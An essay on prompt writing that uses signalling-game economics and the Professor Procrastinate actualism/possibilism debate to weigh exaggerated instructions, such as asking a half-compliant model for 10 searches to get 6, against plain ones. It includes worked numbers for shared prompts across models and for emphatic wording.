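Inflated language can still be informative. In *Naive audience and communication bias*, Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) study a sender and receiver whose goals partly agree. When the receiver may be naive, the sender's language is inflated and the receiver's action is biased, but the message carries more precise information than if both were fully strategic. A model can likewise get a good deal of information from an exaggerated prompt, provided that the most important rules still have the strongest wording.

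That becomes difficult at the top of the scale. The result of Kartik and colleagues depends on there being no highest message, since an analyst can always name a higher price. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2009) analyses senders who lose something by misrepresenting what they know, and finds that they still inflate their language and that some of them bunch together on the highest messages. The number of searches a prompt can ask for has no obvious upper limit, but the strength of words does, and few are stronger than "CRITICAL". If the newspaper applies that label both to spelling the mayor's name correctly and to keeping a crime victim's name out of print, the model can no longer tell from the label that one of these rules matters far more.

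### Professor Procrastinate

The formula shows how to get 6 searches out of a model that only goes halfway, but not whether one should give an instruction that would be wrong if the reader followed it. Moral philosophers have long disputed a similar question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains with the case of Professor Procrastinate. Holly Goldman devised the original case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used a well-known variation in 1986.

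A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get a second-rate job. If she agrees and then doesn't write them, the student will get no job. Procrastinate is able to write the comments, but if she agreed to, she wouldn't write them.

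Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she could do. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing. When writing a prompt, a possibilist would ask for 6 searches, which is right if the model does as asked. An actualist would ask the older model for 10, because it runs 6 when asked for 10.

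The case for actualism rests mainly on consequences. If Procrastinate follows the possibilist's advice and agrees, the student ends up with nothing, and the possibilist would still recommend agreeing if the result were far worse. In Christopher Woodard's example, which has no moral stakes, Smith is afraid of flying and would not board the plane if she bought a ticket. It is hard to believe that she should buy one merely because she could board.

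Possibilists object that actualism excuses people too easily. Procrastinate escapes a duty to the student only because she is unreliable. Actualism can also require terrible acts. If a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualism implies that he ought to kill one today, even though he could kill nobody.

The dispute comes closest to prompting when it concerns advice. Anyone who knew Procrastinate would tell her to decline, which seems to favour actualism. Possibilists reply that the best advice to give may be false. Fred Feldman's example is a contrary child who always does the opposite of what he is told. The child ought to turn right because hundreds of lives depend on it, but one should not tell him to turn right. Douglas Portmore similarly argues that what Procrastinate's advisers ought to say depends on the best that they can do, while what she ought to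 do depends on the best that she can do.

The blog post *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009) answers that advice is irrelevant. A well-wisher who saw Procrastinate accept would despair at her lack of foresight, whether or not anyone had asked for advice. The post argues that when Procrastinate chooses, she controls whether she accepts but not what she will do later. Portmore replies in the comments that people sometimes do control their later conduct, for instance by resolving now to change. The blogger agrees that anyone who can do this should.

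Over-instruction is false advice in Feldman's sense. The developer doesn't want 10 searches but asks for them because the request has a good effect. Feldman's example also shows the danger. Suppose everyone has learned to tell the child "turn left", and one morning he starts to obey. The advice that used to save hundreds of people would now kill them, and "turn right" would be the safe instruction.

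This isn't an objection to actualism, because actualists make the verdict depend on what the person would do now. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter on this point. Procrastinate ought to say no because she wouldn't write if she said yes. If she did say yes and write, that would no longer be true of her. In the same way, the only reason to ask for 10 searches is that the model goes halfway, and the reason disappears when the newspaper replaces the model. An actualist developer would change the prompt the same day, but only if they knew that the new model didn't go halfway.

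Possibilists can express the same thing as a conditional obligation. Procrastinate ought to agree and write the comments, but given that she won't write them, she ought to decline. Similarly, the developer ought to ask for 6, but given that this model goes halfway, they ought to ask for 10. An old prompt usually contains the 10 without the condition that justified it. A developer could record the condition in a note that the model doesn't see, such as "target 6, set to 10 for the spring model", so that whoever migrates the prompt knows what to aim for.

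Jackson and Pargetter, quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), also separate the question of how to value an option from that of which options to compare. Procrastinate should say no if she is choosing only between yes and no, but if she is choosing between whole plans, she should say yes and then write. A developer who compares only numbers will ask for 10, but one who also considers adding a reason, rewriting a vague condition or raising the effort setting may do better by combining one of these with a plain request.

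Some philosophers hold a middle position called securitism, which says that a prediction about what a person will do later counts only if she can't control it now. If Procrastinate would write the comments after putting a deadline in her diary, she can't use her laziness as a reason to decline. This view probably suits prompting best. A developer should accept that the model will follow an instruction only weakly after trying the easy ways to make it follow more closely, and not before.

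The complaint that actualism lets people off too easily matters less for prompts than for people, because it depends on Procrastinate owing the student something. A developer who expects a model to do half of what it is asked isn't excusing anybody. Possibilism still has a practical advantage for prompts, because an instruction that says what the writer wants becomes more accurate as the model becomes more reliable.

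Most of the philosophical literature also assumes that there is a fact about what Procrastinate would do. *Probabilism* instead proposes a solution that allows for an open future. Developers nearly always face an open future. They have at best a probability that a new model will follow an instruction closely, so they have to weigh the possible results, as in the choice between 6, 7.3 and 10.

### Readers who recognise exaggeration

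A more capable model might not take an exaggerated request literally. If it recognises the exaggeration, it can infer what the developer wanted, and a prompt written for an older model will do no harm.

Suppose developers have all learned to write for a default of 2 searches and an uptake of 0.5. Someone who wants 6 searches writes 10, and someone who wants 10 writes 18. A model that knows this can reverse the calculation and make 6 searches when it reads 10. Sophisticated investors infer the true value from the analyst's message in much the same way, but they use it to act in their own interest, whereas the model would use its estimate of the developer's target to do what the developer wants.

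But some developers write plainly. One who asks for 6 and means it gets 4 from this model, and will soon learn to exaggerate. The number alone doesn't show whether a request for 10 comes from an exaggerator who wants 6 or a plain writer who wants 10. If both are equally likely, the guess that minimizes expected squared error is 8, which is wrong by 2 for each of them. The investors in the game avoid this problem because they know how biased the analyst is and every true value has its own message. Prompts, however, come from many thousands of people with different habits.

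A model can sometimes tell from context that an instruction is exaggerated. If a prompt orders a search before every answer and the user says "thank you", a sensible reader would suspect exaggeration. A request for 10 searches contains no such clue. Some absolute rules are also meant literally. If the newspaper forbids the assistant ever to name a crime victim, a model that treats "ever" as exaggeration could do serious harm. This is a fair argument for making models literal, even though old prompts then cause overcompliance, because a developer can correct an exaggerated prompt but can do little about a model that discounts a rule they meant exactly.

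### One prompt for several models

The calculation with two equally likely uptakes also fits a newspaper that knows both uptakes exactly but sends half its questions to each of two models. With separate prompts, it could ask the older model for 10 searches and the newer one for 6.4, and get 6 from each. With a shared prompt, it has to choose one number for both, and the best compromise depends on what share of the questions each model handles.

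| Share of questions sent to the newer model | Best shared request | Searches by the older model | Searches by the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 7.3 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 4.3 | 6.1 |

A newspaper that gradually moves its traffic to a newer model should therefore tone the request down gradually too or, as is usually easier, write a second prompt for the newer model.

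Aiming for an average of 6 searches across the two models would be a mistake. With an even split between them, asking both for 7.7 searches produces that average, because the older model makes 4.9 and the newer one 7.1. The total looks perfect, as it did to the analyst, but reporters who get the older model still receive thinner research than the editor wanted.

Someone who publishes a skill or prompt template for others to download knows even less about how far its instructions will be followed, since it may run on models that don't exist yet. Because those models could follow the instructions to very different degrees, the earlier formula favours a request close to what the writer wants.

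### When plain wording isn't enough

A plain request can still be too weak. At an uptake of 0.25, asking for 6 searches produces 3, and the reporters will be right to complain. A newer model won't necessarily do better, because uptake can be high for one kind of instruction and low for another.

Exaggeration is a poor remedy if the developer isn't sure which case applies. Suppose the uptake is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.9. The request that minimizes expected squared error is about 7.3 searches, almost the same as when the lower possibility was 0.5. It produces 3.3 searches if the uptake is 0.25 and 6.7 if it is 0.9. Asking for 18, the right request for an uptake of 0.25, would produce 16.4 searches if the uptake were 0.9. No single number works well for both, so the developer has to measure the uptake or stop depending on it. For example, the application could run six searches itself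 and give the model the results.

The formula also describes scope better than emphasis. Putting "make 6 searches" in capitals leaves the request at 6 and can only change the uptake. Suppose capitals multiply the uptake by 1.5. The older model's uptake rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so it makes 5 searches instead of 4. The newer model's uptake rises from 0.9 to 1.35, so it makes 7.4 searches, more than the 6 requested.

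An uptake above 1 means the reader has gone further than requested. People seldom do this with advice. In Yaniv's experiment, the final estimate lay between the student's own guess and the adviser's in over 95 per cent of cases. A strictly literal model wouldn't do it either, but Anthropic's warning about emphatic wording implies that some models do.
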